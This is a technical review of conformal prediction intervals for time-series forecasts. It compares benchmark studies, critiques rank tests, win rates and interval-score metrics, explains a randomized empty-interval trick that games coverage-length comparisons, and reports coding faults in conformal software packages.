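The conformal intervals widen with the horizon only as fast as past errors did, whatever the ARIMA formula implies. But there are few errors to calibrate on, and fewer at longer horizons. A 40-month calibration period gives 40 errors for one month ahead and only 29 for 12 months ahead. Those 29 errors also overlap heavily, since 12-month forecasts made in January and February share 11 months of shocks. The calibration period contains only three non-overlapping 12-month spans. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine errors at each horizon, so calibrating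 forecasts up to 12 months ahead takes at least 20 months.

**SPCI** (sequential predictive conformal inference), which Xu and Xie proposed in 2023, estimates the distribution of the next error from the last few errors. It does this with a quantile regression, such as a random forest adapted to estimate quantiles. If large errors tend to follow large errors, the interval widens after a month with a large error.

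SPCI also chooses which part of the estimated distribution to use. A 90% interval can run from the 5% point to the 95% point, or from the 2% point to the 92% point, and SPCI takes the shortest. This narrows the interval when errors are skewed. For errors with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1, the interval from the 5% to the 95% point is 2.94 wide, while the one from 0% to 90% is 2.30. With few data, though, the shortest interval may be short only because of estimation error.

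**AcMCP**, or autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (Wang and Hyndman, 2024), adjusts the half-width directly after each outcome, whereas adaptive conformal inference adjusts the level. For each horizon, the new half-width is the previous one plus three terms. The first is the step size times (1 − α) after a miss, or minus the step size times α after a hit. For a 90% interval with a step size of 10 units, a miss adds 9 and a hit subtracts 1. The second term widens the interval further, by a limited amount, if misses have exceeded 10% over the whole history. The third is a forecast of the next error, based on the overlap between errors from successive multi-step forecasts.

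**Pooled calibration** fits an ARIMA model to each series, sets aside a group of series for calibration, and uses their pooled errors at each horizon to set the intervals for the other series. It assumes that whole series are exchangeable, but not that the months within a series are. Sabashvili adapted it from a 2021 method by Stankeviciute and colleagues, who used a recurrent neural network as the forecaster.

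Pooled calibration aims for a 90% probability that all 12 outcomes fall inside their intervals. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the 12 separate chances, so the method divides the allowed 10% by 12 and gives each month a 99.2% interval, with a 0.83% chance of a miss. This requires at least 119 calibration errors per horizon, or about ten years of errors from a single monthly series.

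### Coverage and ranking

Sabashvili presents the results in charts, not tables. For each method, the table here shows which library supplied the ARIMA forecasts, whether coverage reached 90%, and how the method did on the interval score.

| Method | Library | Reached 90% | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step split | forecast (R) | Yes | First |
| Parametric | statsforecast (Python) | Yes | Second |
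| Adaptive conformal inference | forecast | Yes | Third |
| AcMCP | forecast | Yes | Worse than the top three |
| Pooled across series | statsforecast | Yes | Worse than the top three |
| The statsforecast conformal option | statsforecast | No | Not ranked |
| EnbPI | statsforecast | No | Not ranked |
| SPCI | statsforecast | No | Not ranked |

The parametric interval reached its target coverage, despite its poor record in the M competitions. The 90% nominal level may be part of the reason. If sales errors have heavy tails, the normal interval covers too much at 90%, which can offset the errors that the formula leaves out. This would help less, or not at all, at 95% or 99%. The chart also shows only average coverage over all series.

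SPCI had the lowest coverage. Sabashvili attributes the failing methods' shortfalls to their assumptions about how errors depend on one another. The forecast horizon may be another cause. The description of SPCI covers only the next month, and Sabashvili does not explain how SPCI or EnbPI produced intervals up to 12 months ahead. If the benchmark used one-month errors at every horizon, the intervals would be too narrow. For a random walk, they would cover only 53% of outcomes on average over the 12 months. The statsforecast option probably failed because its default settings use very few past errors.

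To compare the five methods that reached 90%, Sabashvili ranked them by interval score on each series, with 1 for the best. Ranking within each series avoids adding up scores from companies of very different sizes. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Conover-Friedman test compares the methods in pairs.

In the first round, multi-step split, parametric and adaptive conformal intervals did significantly better than AcMCP and the pooled method, but did not differ significantly from one another. Sabashvili then ran these three on a larger collection of series, where multi-step split ranked first, the parametric interval second and adaptive conformal inference third.

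More series can turn a tie into a ranking without any change in the size of the differences. For three methods on N series, the Friedman statistic, ignoring ties, is

N × [(R₁ − 2)² + (R₂ − 2)² + (R₃ − 2)²]

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the average ranks, and 2 is the value to expect if the methods are equally good. At the 5% level, a difference is significant if the statistic exceeds 5.99. Average ranks of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 give 2 with 100 series and 60 with 3,000. The first is well within the range of chance and the second far outside it, though the methods differ by the same amount.

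When three methods are ranked, one with average rank R loses a share (R − 1)/2 of its comparisons with the other two. Sabashvili's chart for the second round runs from 1.6 to 2.3, so even the best method lost at least 30% of its comparisons.

### How large the gain might be

Ranks don't show whether a method wins by 1% or by 30%. A method that scores 99 against another's 100 on two series and 150 against 100 on a third has the better average rank but the worse average score. A retailer therefore can't learn from the benchmark how much multi-step split would improve on the interval the software already supplies.

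The best available figure comes from Zaborowski and colleagues. For 14,407 monthly M4 series, each at least 27 years long, they forecast each of the last 12 months from 1 to 12 months ahead. Their benchmark was the normal distribution from R's forecast package. They scored the whole forecast distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, approximated by averaging the pinball loss over 99 quantiles, and reported no coverage or width for individual intervals.

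Conformal prediction around ARIMA forecasts improved this score by 3.7% when it used errors from the fitting data and by 3.4% when it used errors from real one-step forecasts. The fitting errors may have given the larger improvement partly because each series had 72 more of them.

This version of conformal prediction only partly resembles multi-step split conformal prediction. It ranks one-month errors and scales them up for longer horizons in the same proportion as the ARIMA formula. When it uses fitting errors, even the one-month scale comes from the formula. The 3.7% therefore measures only the gain from replacing the shape of the normal curve. Using a separate pool of errors for each horizon might gain more, by correcting how the width grows, or less, because the pools are smaller. Each pool would have well over 200 errors with series this long, but only a few dozen for a shop with five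 years of sales.

In the same study, a GARCH model of the fitting errors tied for the best rank around ARIMA, even though its average gain was only 2.7%, less than that of conformal prediction. Zaborowski and colleagues tested eight variants, and only two ranked significantly above the normal benchmark for all three forecasters (ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta). One sorted the signed errors from the fitting data, and the other was a quantile regression on past forecasts. Neither was conformal prediction with absolute errors, so the conformal advantage may not carry over to every base forecaster.

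### Weaknesses of the design

Sabashvili ran the two best methods with different software, using the R library for the multi-step split intervals and the Python library for the parametric ones. Both libraries select an ARIMA model automatically but can choose different models for the same series, so some of the difference in interval score may come from the point forecasts. Computing both kinds of interval from the same stored forecasts would have avoided this problem. All three methods that missed the target also used the Python library, although the parametric interval reached 90% with the same software.

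Using default settings for every method is consistent, but the defaults suit some methods better than others. A default step size or number of calibration windows may work well for long daily series and badly for short monthly ones. The results for the failing methods therefore apply to the software as supplied, and a forecaster who adjusted the settings might get better coverage.

The pooled method was bound to do badly on the interval score. If errors are normal, its 99.2% intervals are 60% wider than 90% intervals, and their expected 90% interval score is 29% worse even with perfect calibration. The published formula also gives every series the same width at each horizon, which would be far too large for a small shop if the calibration group includes large companies. Sabashvili doesn't mention rescaling the sales. The benchmark measures this method's joint coverage, the share of 12-month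 paths that stay entirely inside the intervals, so its 90% isn't comparable with the other methods' 90%.

Sabashvili does not name the source of the series, their length or the size of the larger collection. It is unclear whether the first round or the second used 3,000 series. The rank test also assumes the series are independent. If they end in the same year, one recession or holiday season affects many of them, and the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent series would provide.

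The benchmark excludes computationally intensive methods but reports no running times. The two best methods probably differ greatly in running time, because multi-step split needs forecasts from many past dates. On the long M4 series, Zaborowski and colleagues needed 1.1 seconds per series for the ARIMA fit behind a parametric interval and 3.3 minutes for the 240 refits that supplied real one-step errors. At that rate, 3,000 such series on one thread would take 55 minutes for the parametric fits and nearly seven days for the refits. Shorter sales series would need fewer refits, and a company that had stored its past forecasts would need none.

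## The simplest conformal interval against 19 methods on 2,217 series

Multi-step split conformal prediction did well around ARIMA forecasts, but it requires refitting the model for many past dates. *Report the Floor* (Manokhin, June 2026) tested a conformal interval that has no model to fit. The paper argues that researchers who propose learned forecasting methods seldom compare them with this interval and should be required to.

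### An interval around the last value

Suppose a shop sold 52, 55, 49, 50, 58, 54, 61, 59, 68 and 63 units of a product over the last ten days. The baseline takes the last value, 63, as the forecast for tomorrow. Past one-day changes serve as the errors:

1. List the sizes of the daily changes: 3, 6, 1, 8, 4, 7, 2, 9 and 5.
2. Find the conformal rank. For an 80% interval it is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest change is 8.
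3. Add and subtract that change, which gives 55 to 71.

If tomorrow's sales are 70, the new change of 7 is added to the list and the next interval is 70 ± 8. The forecast has no fitted parameters, so every past change is a genuine forecast error and the whole history can be used for calibration. A 95% interval needs at least 19 changes.

The textbook normal interval for a random walk, as in the lecture slides *The forecasters' toolbox*, is centred on the same forecast but widens with the square root of the horizon. The shop's changes have a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the 80% normal interval for tomorrow is 63 ± 7.2, close to Manokhin's conformal interval of 63 ± 8. Four days ahead, the normal interval has doubled to ± 14.4, while Manokhin's is still ± 8. This difference does not affect a test of one-step forecasts.

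### The one-step test

Manokhin collected 2,373 series from nine public sources and dropped 156 that were too short. Each method trained on 800 points and then forecast the next 300 one at a time, with each outcome known before the next forecast. The nominal coverage level was 95%. Each series therefore needed 1,100 points, which is more than 90 years of monthly data. Monthly sales could not have qualified, so the results provide little evidence about short business series like Sabashvili's.

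Of the 19 comparators, two take quantiles of past values, either all of them or only those from the same season. Three are versions of NPTS, an Amazon forecaster that Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues describe in *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster* (2023). NPTS draws its forecasts at random from past values, favouring recent ones or those from the same season.

Conformal Seasonal Pools (CSP) is Manokhin's own method, from *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026). To forecast tomorrow's noon value, it would usually draw half its samples from past noon values and make the other half by adding randomly chosen past day-to-day changes to today's noon value.

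Most of the remaining methods are conformal, including adaptive conformal inference and SPCI. The learned conformal methods all forecast from recent values with the same kind of ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting. The test therefore compares combinations of a forecaster and an interval method, and either part can be the reason a combination wins.

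One of these methods, conformalized quantile regression (CQR), starts from two fitted limits instead of a point forecast. For a 95% interval, the limits come from regressions for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Each calibration outcome gets a score equal to its distance outside the limits, or minus its distance to the nearer limit if it fell inside. CQR picks one score by the usual conformal rank and moves both limits outward by that amount, or inward if the score is negative. With limits of 420 and 580 and a chosen score of 12, the interval is 408 to 592.

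CQR has the same coverage guarantee as split conformal prediction for exchangeable data, but its intervals can vary in width from case to case. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) reports a simulated example with uneven noise in which CQR's 90% intervals averaged 1.99 in width, against 2.91 for split conformal prediction. Coverage was about 91% for both.

### Win rates and the size of the differences

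The table shows the share of series on which the last-value baseline had a better interval score than the other method. The last column gives the median difference between the baseline's score and the other method's, as a percentage of the other method's score. A negative figure favours the baseline.

| Compared with | Baseline wins | Median difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of same-season values | 92% | −36.0% |
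| Quantiles of all past values | 90% | −42.2% |
| NPTS, strongly favouring recent values | 73% | −21.7% |
| CSP | 71% | −25.9% |
| Seasonal NPTS | 64% | −20.4% |
| NaiveDiffInterval | 49% | 0.0% |
| Quantile regression | 48% | +2.4% |
| CQR | 44% | +9.4% |
| EnbPI | 39% | +6.1% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 33% | +9.5% |
| EnsCQR (an ensemble version of CQR) | 28% | +32.9% |
| AgACI | 26% | +13.1% |
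| SPCI | 24% | +29.0% |

The methods that lose to the baseline rely wholly or partly on past values as forecasts, and one step ahead the latest value is usually a better guide than a value from last week. The baseline ties with NaiveDiffInterval. Manokhin does not define this method, but its name suggests that it uses quantiles of past changes around the last value, without the conformal rank. With 799 changes, the conformal rule picks the 760th smallest, and an ordinary 95% quantile would pick almost the same one. If NaiveDiffInterval does work this way, the conformal step adds almost nothing here, and the baseline does well because of its point forecast.

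Win rates, like ranks, don't show how large the differences are, and *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* leaves them out for that reason. In the table, EnbPI beats the baseline on more series than CQR does, but its median lead is smaller. AgACI and EnsCQR win about equally often, yet the median gap is 13% for one and 33% for the other.

Results vary widely around the median. On the middle half of the series, the baseline scores between 1% and 68% worse than SPCI. The percentages also depend on which score is the reference, so a baseline score 26% below CSP's is the same as a CSP score 35% above the baseline's. When both gaps are measured relative to the better score, the baseline's typical lead over CSP is larger than SPCI's over the baseline.

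The baseline's standing also depends heavily on the kind of data. One dataset of road-traffic records supplies 862 of the 2,217 series, and the baseline beat SPCI on only 4% of them. Without that dataset, the baseline's win rate against SPCI would rise from 24% to about 37%. Manokhin's breakdown by source shows the baseline ahead of CSP on eight of the nine sources and behind SPCI on six, although the text gives the number as seven in both cases. These errors don't affect the conclusion.

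### Every reported method missed the 95% target

The baseline covered 91% of outcomes on average, and no comparator did better. Adaptive conformal inference covered 90%, SPCI 89%, CQR 86% and CSP 85%. The baseline still missed 9% of outcomes when it should have missed 5%, so Manokhin is generous in calling it well calibrated.

A shortfall of 4 points over some 665,000 forecasts is too large to be due to chance. The more likely cause is that later changes were larger than earlier ones. The baseline gives a change from 800 steps ago the same weight as the latest one, so it reacts slowly when a series becomes more volatile. The study doesn't report how coverage varies across series, and for some it may be far below 91%.

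The reported 90% coverage for adaptive conformal inference is odd, because the method's update rule limits how far the share of misses can drift from its target. With a step size of 0.01 and infinite intervals whenever the working level drops below zero, the share of misses over 300 steps can exceed the target by at most about 2 points, so coverage would be at least 93%. The lower figure suggests that the default step size was much smaller or that the software replaced infinite intervals with finite ones.

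The baseline's intervals were 13% to 36% wider than those of the adaptive methods that beat it on score. Part of the extra width comes from its better coverage, since for normal errors an interval that covers 91% is about 6% wider than one that covers 89%. The rest must come mainly from the adaptive methods' better forecasts or from widths that follow changes in volatility, so their better scores reflect a real advantage. But none of these intervals achieved 95% coverage. For normal errors, the baseline's intervals would have to be about 16% wider to reach it.

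### What a p-value adds with 2,217 pairs

For the comparison with CSP, Manokhin reports a p-value of about 7.6 × 10⁻¹³⁵ from a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains and losses balance. As in Sabashvili's rank tests, the p-value is this small in large part because there are so many series. *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017) notes that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. In a simpler test that only counts wins, a method compared on 100 independent series needs a win rate of 59.8% to be significantly better at the 5% level. With 2,217 series it needs only 52.1%, which is too small an advantage to justify choosing a method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends giving the absolute difference first, then the percentage, and the test result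 last.

Manokhin largely follows this advice, grouping the methods by win rate and median difference. Manokhin also states that the p-value does not help rank the methods at this sample size, although the abstract still reports it.

Like Sabashvili's tests, these treat the series as independent. On that assumption, 2,217 series give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 73% for the 71% win rate against CSP. But hundreds of road sensors in one network share the same rush hours and holidays, so the true uncertainty is larger.

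### Forecasts 24 to 30 steps ahead

The second test compared eight methods on six datasets: electricity use, exchange rates, solar power, taxi trips, road traffic and Wikipedia page views. Each method forecast 24 hours or 30 days ahead from 380 combinations of series and starting date. The test ranked the methods by continuous ranked probability score, and a lower average rank is better.

| Method | Average rank | Coverage at a nominal 95% |
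|---|---|---|
| CSP, adaptive version | 3.49 | 89% |
| CSP, fixed version | 3.59 | 89% |
| Seasonal NPTS | 4.00 | 91% |
| DeepNPTS | 4.46 | 66% |
| Switching baseline | 4.61 | 84% |
| Seasonal baseline | 4.74 | 85% |
| NPTS | 5.37 | 95% |
| Last-value baseline | 5.74 | 76% |

The last-value baseline came last because it keeps its one-step width at every horizon. On a true random walk, such a 95% interval would cover 67% of outcomes four steps ahead and 31% at 24 steps, averaging 48% over the 24 steps. Coverage fell less on the real series, probably because daily cycles keep pulling most of them back toward earlier values. On the four hourly datasets, it fell from 99% in the first hour to 64% midway through the 24-hour forecast. The textbook normal interval widens with the horizon and would have been a natural competitor, but Manokhin included no parametric interval in this test.

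The seasonal baseline starts from the seasonal naive forecast instead and takes its width from past differences between seasons. It did very badly one step ahead, where its typical score was more than twice SPCI's, but it did better over a whole day.

Manokhin's proposed remedy, ConformalNaive+, switches between these two baselines. For each horizon, it compares the median change over that many steps with the median change over one season and uses the baseline with the smaller median change. Suppose electricity use typically changes by 8 units over one hour, 11 over two and 15 over three, and differs by 12 from the same hour the day before. The rule then uses the latest value for the first two hours and yesterday's values from the third hour on. In the hourly data, the switch came after two or three hours, and coverage stayed between 85% and 99% at every horizon.

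The gain across all six datasets was small, with an average rank of 4.61 against 4.74 for the seasonal baseline alone. The rule also doesn't fix the underlying fault, because both of its intervals keep the same width at every horizon. If a series has no season, the two baselines are identical, so the intervals for a share price would still be far too narrow after a month. Even with a weekly season, the textbook variance on day 30 is five times that of the first week.

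A more direct remedy is to rank past errors separately for each horizon, as multi-step split conformal prediction does. *pyconformal* (2026) tested this method on last-value and seasonal forecasts of three real series (births, electricity and a river), made from 1,500 successive dates. The intervals reached their 90% target, and there was no model to refit because the forecasts came from simple rules.

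### The neural forecaster's 66%

DeepNPTS is the neural version of NPTS. A network assigns a probability to each value in a recent stretch of the series, called the context, and the forecast distribution consists of those values with those probabilities. DeepNPTS covered only 66% of outcomes, compared with 84% for the switching baseline and 85% for the seasonal one. The study's abstract gives 84–85% for the simple baselines in general, but the last-value version covered 76%.

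The DeepNPTS misses came in clusters. In the worst tenth of the forecasts, the interval contained at most about 3% of the outcomes. This can happen because the network can only forecast values that occur in its context, so if the series moves above all of them, every step is a miss.

But Manokhin ran DeepNPTS under conditions quite different from those its designers intended. Rangapuram and colleagues trained one network on all the series in a dataset, tuned its settings, and gave it 200 or 300 passes through the data. Manokhin trained a new network on each series, with 50 passes and no tuning. He also used a context of 4 times the forecast horizon, compared with 28 times for most datasets in the original work. For hourly data, that is four days instead of four weeks. In an example forecast of road traffic, Rangapuram and colleagues found that the network gave the highest probabilities to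 the latest value and to the value at the same hour one week earlier. A four-day context doesn't include the value from a week earlier.

They also report that DeepNPTS was well calibrated on the traffic data. The 66% is therefore evidence about a small, briefly trained version of the network, and Manokhin agrees that it applies only to the configuration tested.

### The author's own methods

Manokhin is the study's only author and devised CSP, these particular conformal versions of both baselines, and the switching rule. The study reports a one-step result that goes against CSP, which suggests candour, but that test used CSP outside the setting it was built for, seasonal forecasts many steps ahead. CSP wins on a benchmark that Manokhin set up a month earlier to compare it with DeepNPTS.

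That earlier paper reports at least 95% coverage on every dataset for the adaptive version of CSP, which is impossible because the method's average is 89%. It also reports using ten series from each dataset, but Rangapuram and colleagues list only eight exchange rates, so some of the ten exchange-rate series may be repeats.

Mistakes in an author's own benchmark can be much larger. Moudiki (2025) compared methods on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition and reported 100% coverage for the author's conformal method at a nominal 95%. The published code checks that method's intervals against its own point forecasts, but checks the competing methods against the real data. Manokhin has archived the scores for every series and forecast, so other researchers can recompute the win rates with each source weighted equally, or without the traffic data.

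## An interval that looks shorter and is less useful

Manokhin ranked methods by the interval score, which combines width with a penalty for misses. In many studies of conformal methods, researchers report only coverage and average width, and prefer the method with shorter intervals at the same coverage. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, show that a forecaster can win such a comparison by sometimes giving a worthless answer, chosen at random.

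### Empty intervals at random

They call their method the prejudicial trick and present it as a warning. It can be added to any conformal method:

1. Choose a probability p between 1 − α and 1, for example 0.95 for a 90% target.
2. For each new forecast, draw a random number. With probability 1 − p, here 5%, return an empty interval, meaning the point forecast alone with zero width.
3. Otherwise return the usual interval at the higher level (1 − α)/p, here 94.7%.

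The empty intervals contain almost no outcomes, and the other 95% of intervals contain 94.7% of their outcomes. Overall coverage is therefore 0.95 × 94.7% = 90%, so the conformal guarantee still holds.

Checking coverage within groups does not reveal the trick either, because the random draw does not depend on the type of case. If the original method has the right coverage in every group at every level, so does the altered one. If the original covers too little, the trick can even seem to help. In a US survey of medical spending, for example, coverage for people with high blood pressure rose from 75.5% to 81.8%. The higher level must have raised it to about 86%, and the empty intervals then reduced that by a twentieth.

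### The two doctors

Min and colleagues illustrate the trick with two doctors who predict recovery times. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient 0 to 4 years. Bob tells a random three quarters of patients 0 to 5 years and tells the rest 0 years. Alice's intervals cover 60% of patients, and so do Bob's, since 0.75 × 80% = 60%. Alice's average width is 4 years and Bob's is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years, so Bob's intervals are shorter on average with the same coverage.

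The interval score reverses this. At the 60% level α is 0.4, so each year by which an interval misses costs 2/0.4 = 5. To compare the doctors, split each patient's recovery time into the part before year 4, the part between years 4 and 5, and the part after year 5. Call the averages of these parts over all patients *early*, *middle* and *late*. The expected scores are

Alice = 4 + 5 × (middle + late)

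Bob = 0.75 × (5 + 5 × late) + 0.25 × 5 × (early + middle + late)

Subtracting gives

Bob − Alice = −0.25 + 1.25 × early − 3.75 × middle

The late part cancels, so it doesn't matter how long the slowest patients take. The 40% of patients who need more than 4 years each contribute 4 years to the early part, so its average is at least 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. They each contribute at most one year to the middle part, so its average is at most 0.4. Bob's score is therefore worse by at least −0.25 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.25 for any distribution that fits the two stated figures.

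The gap is this small only if 60% of patients recover immediately and the next 20% take exactly 5 years. If recovery times are instead spread evenly between 0 and 4 years for the first 60%, between 4 and 5 years for the next 20%, and between 5 and 7 years for the slowest 20%, Alice scores 6.5 and Bob 8.6.

### When the trick shortens the average

The average width after the trick is p times the width at the higher level. The trick reduces the average width only if the width per point of coverage is lower at the higher level than at the target. The doctors' figures meet this condition, because 5 years for 80% coverage is fewer years per point than 4 years for 60%.

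Normal errors centred on the forecast don't meet this condition. At 90% coverage the ideal interval is 3.29σ wide. At 94.7% it is 3.88σ wide, which gives an average width of 0.95 × 3.88σ = 3.68σ, so the trick makes the average interval 12% wider. Min and colleagues prove that the trick fails for normal errors at every target level and every p. It also fails for any errors that become steadily rarer as they get larger in absolute size, including heavy-tailed ones, because each additional point of coverage requires more width than the last.

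The trick works when small errors are rare. Min and colleagues simulated a linear model whose noise has two peaks far from zero, so the point forecast lies in a gap where almost no outcomes fall. An interval around it covers almost nothing until it spans the gap, and then a little more width adds a lot of coverage. With p = 0.96, the average width fell from 22.89 to 22.61, while coverage rose from 90.6% to 90.9%. The fall in width is about as large as its standard error over the five runs, but it was clearer at an 80% target, from 21.89 to 21.26.

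The appendix puts the peaks at ±20, which would give widths above 42, so the published widths probably come from peaks at ±10. With peaks at ±10 and a standard deviation of 1, the theoretical width falls from 22.56 to 22.15. The expected interval score rises from 23.5 to 30.7, because each empty interval misses by about 10 units, which adds a penalty of about 200 points. Neither interval suits these data, since two separate ranges, one around each peak, would cover 90% with a combined width of 6.6.

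The tests on real data used ten public datasets, a neural network as the base forecaster, a 90% target and p = 0.95. The trick shortened the average interval on nine of the ten, and coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. Four of the results were:

| Dataset | Bias added to the forecaster | Width of split conformal intervals | Width with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 20 | 42.34 | 41.92 |
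| Bike rentals | 10 | 20.46 | 19.59 |
| Facebook comments, second set | 10 | 20.97 | 21.01 |
| School test scores | 5 | 10.14 | 9.63 |

The second column limits what these results show, because Min and colleagues added a constant bias to imitate a badly specified model, and that bias accounts for nearly all the width. On the bike data, an interval that covers errors of about 10 units in either direction must be about 20 units wide. For normal errors with a constant bias, the trick with p = 0.95 shortens a 90% interval only if the bias exceeds about five standard deviations. A forecaster could remove such a bias by ranking signed errors instead of absolute ones, since a constant bias then shifts the limits without widening the interval.

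Counting empty intervals isn't enough to detect this trick. Min and colleagues also tried it with very short intervals instead of empty ones, and the average width still fell on all ten datasets.

### What the interval score protects against

The interval score is proper, so its expected value is lowest when the interval's endpoints are the true α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. A forecaster who picks intervals at random can't get a lower expected score, because it is an average of the intervals' expected scores, and each of those is at least this minimum.

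Random intervals also score no better, on average, than a fixed interval with their average limits. For any given outcome, the penalty is zero inside the interval and grows in a straight line outside it, so the score is a convex function of the limits. Bob would therefore do at least as well by always saying 0 to 3.75 years, which is as wide as his random intervals are on average, even though fewer than 60% of patients would recover within that time.

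Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) show in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that many scores reward reporting the true quantiles. Of these, only the interval score and its rescaled versions stay the same when the interval and the outcome shift together and also treat misses above and below alike.

However, the true quantiles need not give the shortest interval with the right coverage. With the exponential errors from the earlier SPCI example, the shortest 90% interval has an expected score of 4.30, while the wider one from the 5% to the 95% point scores 3.97. A method that searches for the shortest interval, as SPCI does, therefore gets a worse score here even if it finds that interval exactly. Alice's interval also scores worse than the one between the true quantiles. With the evenly spread recovery times above, the 20% and 80% points are 1.33 and 5 years, and the interval between them scores 5.3 against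 Alice's 6.5.

Using another score can't fix this, because Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score rewards the shortest interval across broad classes of distributions. Suppose 90% of outcomes in one market are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest between 2 and 5, so the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. In a second market, the 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the shortest interval is 0 to 2. If even one case in a million comes from the second market, the interval from 0 to 1 covers slightly less than 90%, and the shortest valid interval becomes 0 to 2. But one case in a million barely changes any expected score, so if 0 to 1 had the better expected score before, it still would.

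With whole-number data, such as small sales counts, different intervals can tie on expected score. In an example from the same paper, an outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. At the 80% level, the intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%.

The interval score also changes little when the limits vary moderately at random around their true values. If the errors are normal and a 90% interval is randomly either 10% too wide or 10% too narrow, its expected score is only 1.4% worse than the ideal interval's. Users would probably still want to know that the width varies at random.

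### Interval stability

Min and colleagues propose a direct measure of this, called interval stability. To compute it, they run a method repeatedly on the same case with the same calibration data, take the variance of the width, and average over cases. Despite the name, a high value means the intervals are unstable. The value is zero for plain split conformal prediction around a fixed forecaster, and p(1 − p) times the squared width of the non-empty interval for the trick.

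On the bike data, that formula gives about 20, but the published table has 0.58. The table's figures for the other datasets don't fit the formula either, so all of its figures are best read only as zero or nonzero.

Several ordinary methods contain randomness that the measure would flag:

- **Bootstrap methods and EnbPI** draw random samples of past data or errors.
- **SPCI** often uses a random forest, which changes each time it is trained.
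- **Monte Carlo dropout** switches off random parts of a neural network for each of many forecasts and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Deep ensembles get the spread from networks with different random starting points.
- **Localized conformal prediction** divides each past error by an estimate of how hard that case was, and multiplies by the new case's estimate to set its interval. A neural network often supplies these estimates.

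In the published table, localized conformal prediction has values from 0.01 to 1.41, and its value is higher than the trick's on two datasets. Min and colleagues do not conclude that the shorter intervals from localized conformal prediction are illusory, but they warn that retraining the difficulty estimate several times and reporting the best run would be cherry-picking.

Interval width can vary a lot between random seeds. In *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran seven conformal methods with five seeds each. On hourly wind power data with one of their two neural forecasters, the average width and its standard deviation across seeds were 63.4 ± 0.7 for split conformal prediction, 58.3 ± 9.0 for SPCI and 73.2 ± 10.4 for HopCPT, which uses a neural network to find similar past cases. The seeds may also have changed the forecaster, but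 all methods shared the same forecasts, so the small spread for split conformal prediction suggests that this had little effect on width. SPCI's interval score varied by only 1.7%, against 15% for its width, so most of the instability would not have been visible in a table of scores alone.

A method can have a stability value of zero and still give poor intervals. If Bob gave the zero answer to patients whose file number ends in certain digits, he would give each patient the same interval every time and pass the stability test, but his interval score would still be poor. The two measures therefore work best together.

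### Infinite and zero widths

Average width can also mislead when no one has manipulated the intervals. A single infinite interval from adaptive conformal inference makes both the mean width and the mean interval score infinite.

Zaffran and colleagues dealt with infinite intervals in two ways, by reporting the median width and by replacing each infinite width with a finite one before taking the mean. The two can give opposite answers. In their simulations with moderately strong dependence, larger step sizes lowered the median width but raised the mean. Larger steps make the typical interval shorter but infinite intervals more frequent, and the median would stay finite even if 49% of the intervals were infinite. The median does expose the empty-interval trick, though, since Bob's median width is 5 years and Alice's is 4.

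The median width does not show how many intervals are infinite, so it helps to report their share as well. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) reports this share for its own adaptive method, along with the median and mean width.

The other remedy is a cap, which replaces infinite limits with finite ones before computing the mean width or the interval score. The size of the cap can decide the result. If 2% of intervals are infinite and the rest are 10 units wide, a cap of 100 gives a mean width of 11.8 and a cap of 1,000 gives 29.8. Zaffran and colleagues set theirs at twice the largest error, which is known only after the test. A natural limit is better where one exists, such as the price bounds that market rules set for electricity. All methods in a comparison need the same cap, and a capped interval that no longer contains the outcome should count as a miss.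 Otherwise coverage is computed from the infinite interval, which always contains the outcome, while width is computed from the capped one.

Zero widths can also arise by accident. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, find interval limits by searching outward from the median forecast until a candidate value becomes too unusual. If the search finds no limit on either side, even after a retry with a finer and deeper grid, their procedure returns only the median. They note that heavy tails can push the limits beyond the search grid, so the method may return a zero-width interval when a very wide one is needed.

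The same paper modifies the interval score so that, if coverage falls below the nominal level by more than chance would explain, every miss penalty is multiplied by a factor that grows with the shortfall. With 1,000 test outcomes and a 90% target, the threshold is 88.4% coverage, and at 85% coverage the factor is about 1.6. The threshold assumes independent outcomes, which is doubtful for time series. The modified score also loses the property that makes the original hard to manipulate, because a forecaster may now gain by issuing limits wider than the true quantiles to keep coverage above the threshold. The change does not help against the empty-interval trick, which has the right coverage and already does badly on the ordinary score.

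## Coverage faults in thirteen software packages

Researchers usually compare interval methods using published software, so a coding mistake can make a method look weaker or sharper than it is. In *pyconformal*, dated November 26, 2026, Manokhin audited thirteen Python and R packages and found about thirty faults. Fifteen lowered coverage, or put a bound on risk below its stated level, without any error or warning.

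For most tests, Manokhin drew independent data from one distribution, which makes them exchangeable, and either kept the forecasting model fixed or gave the package ready-made forecasts. Split conformal prediction must then cover at least 90% of outcomes at a 90% target, so any shortfall beyond chance comes from the conformal step. Manokhin also read five of the packages (MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC, TorchCP and conformal-tights) module by module and traced each fault in them to a line of code. For each fault, Manokhin wrote a script that reproduces it using only that package.

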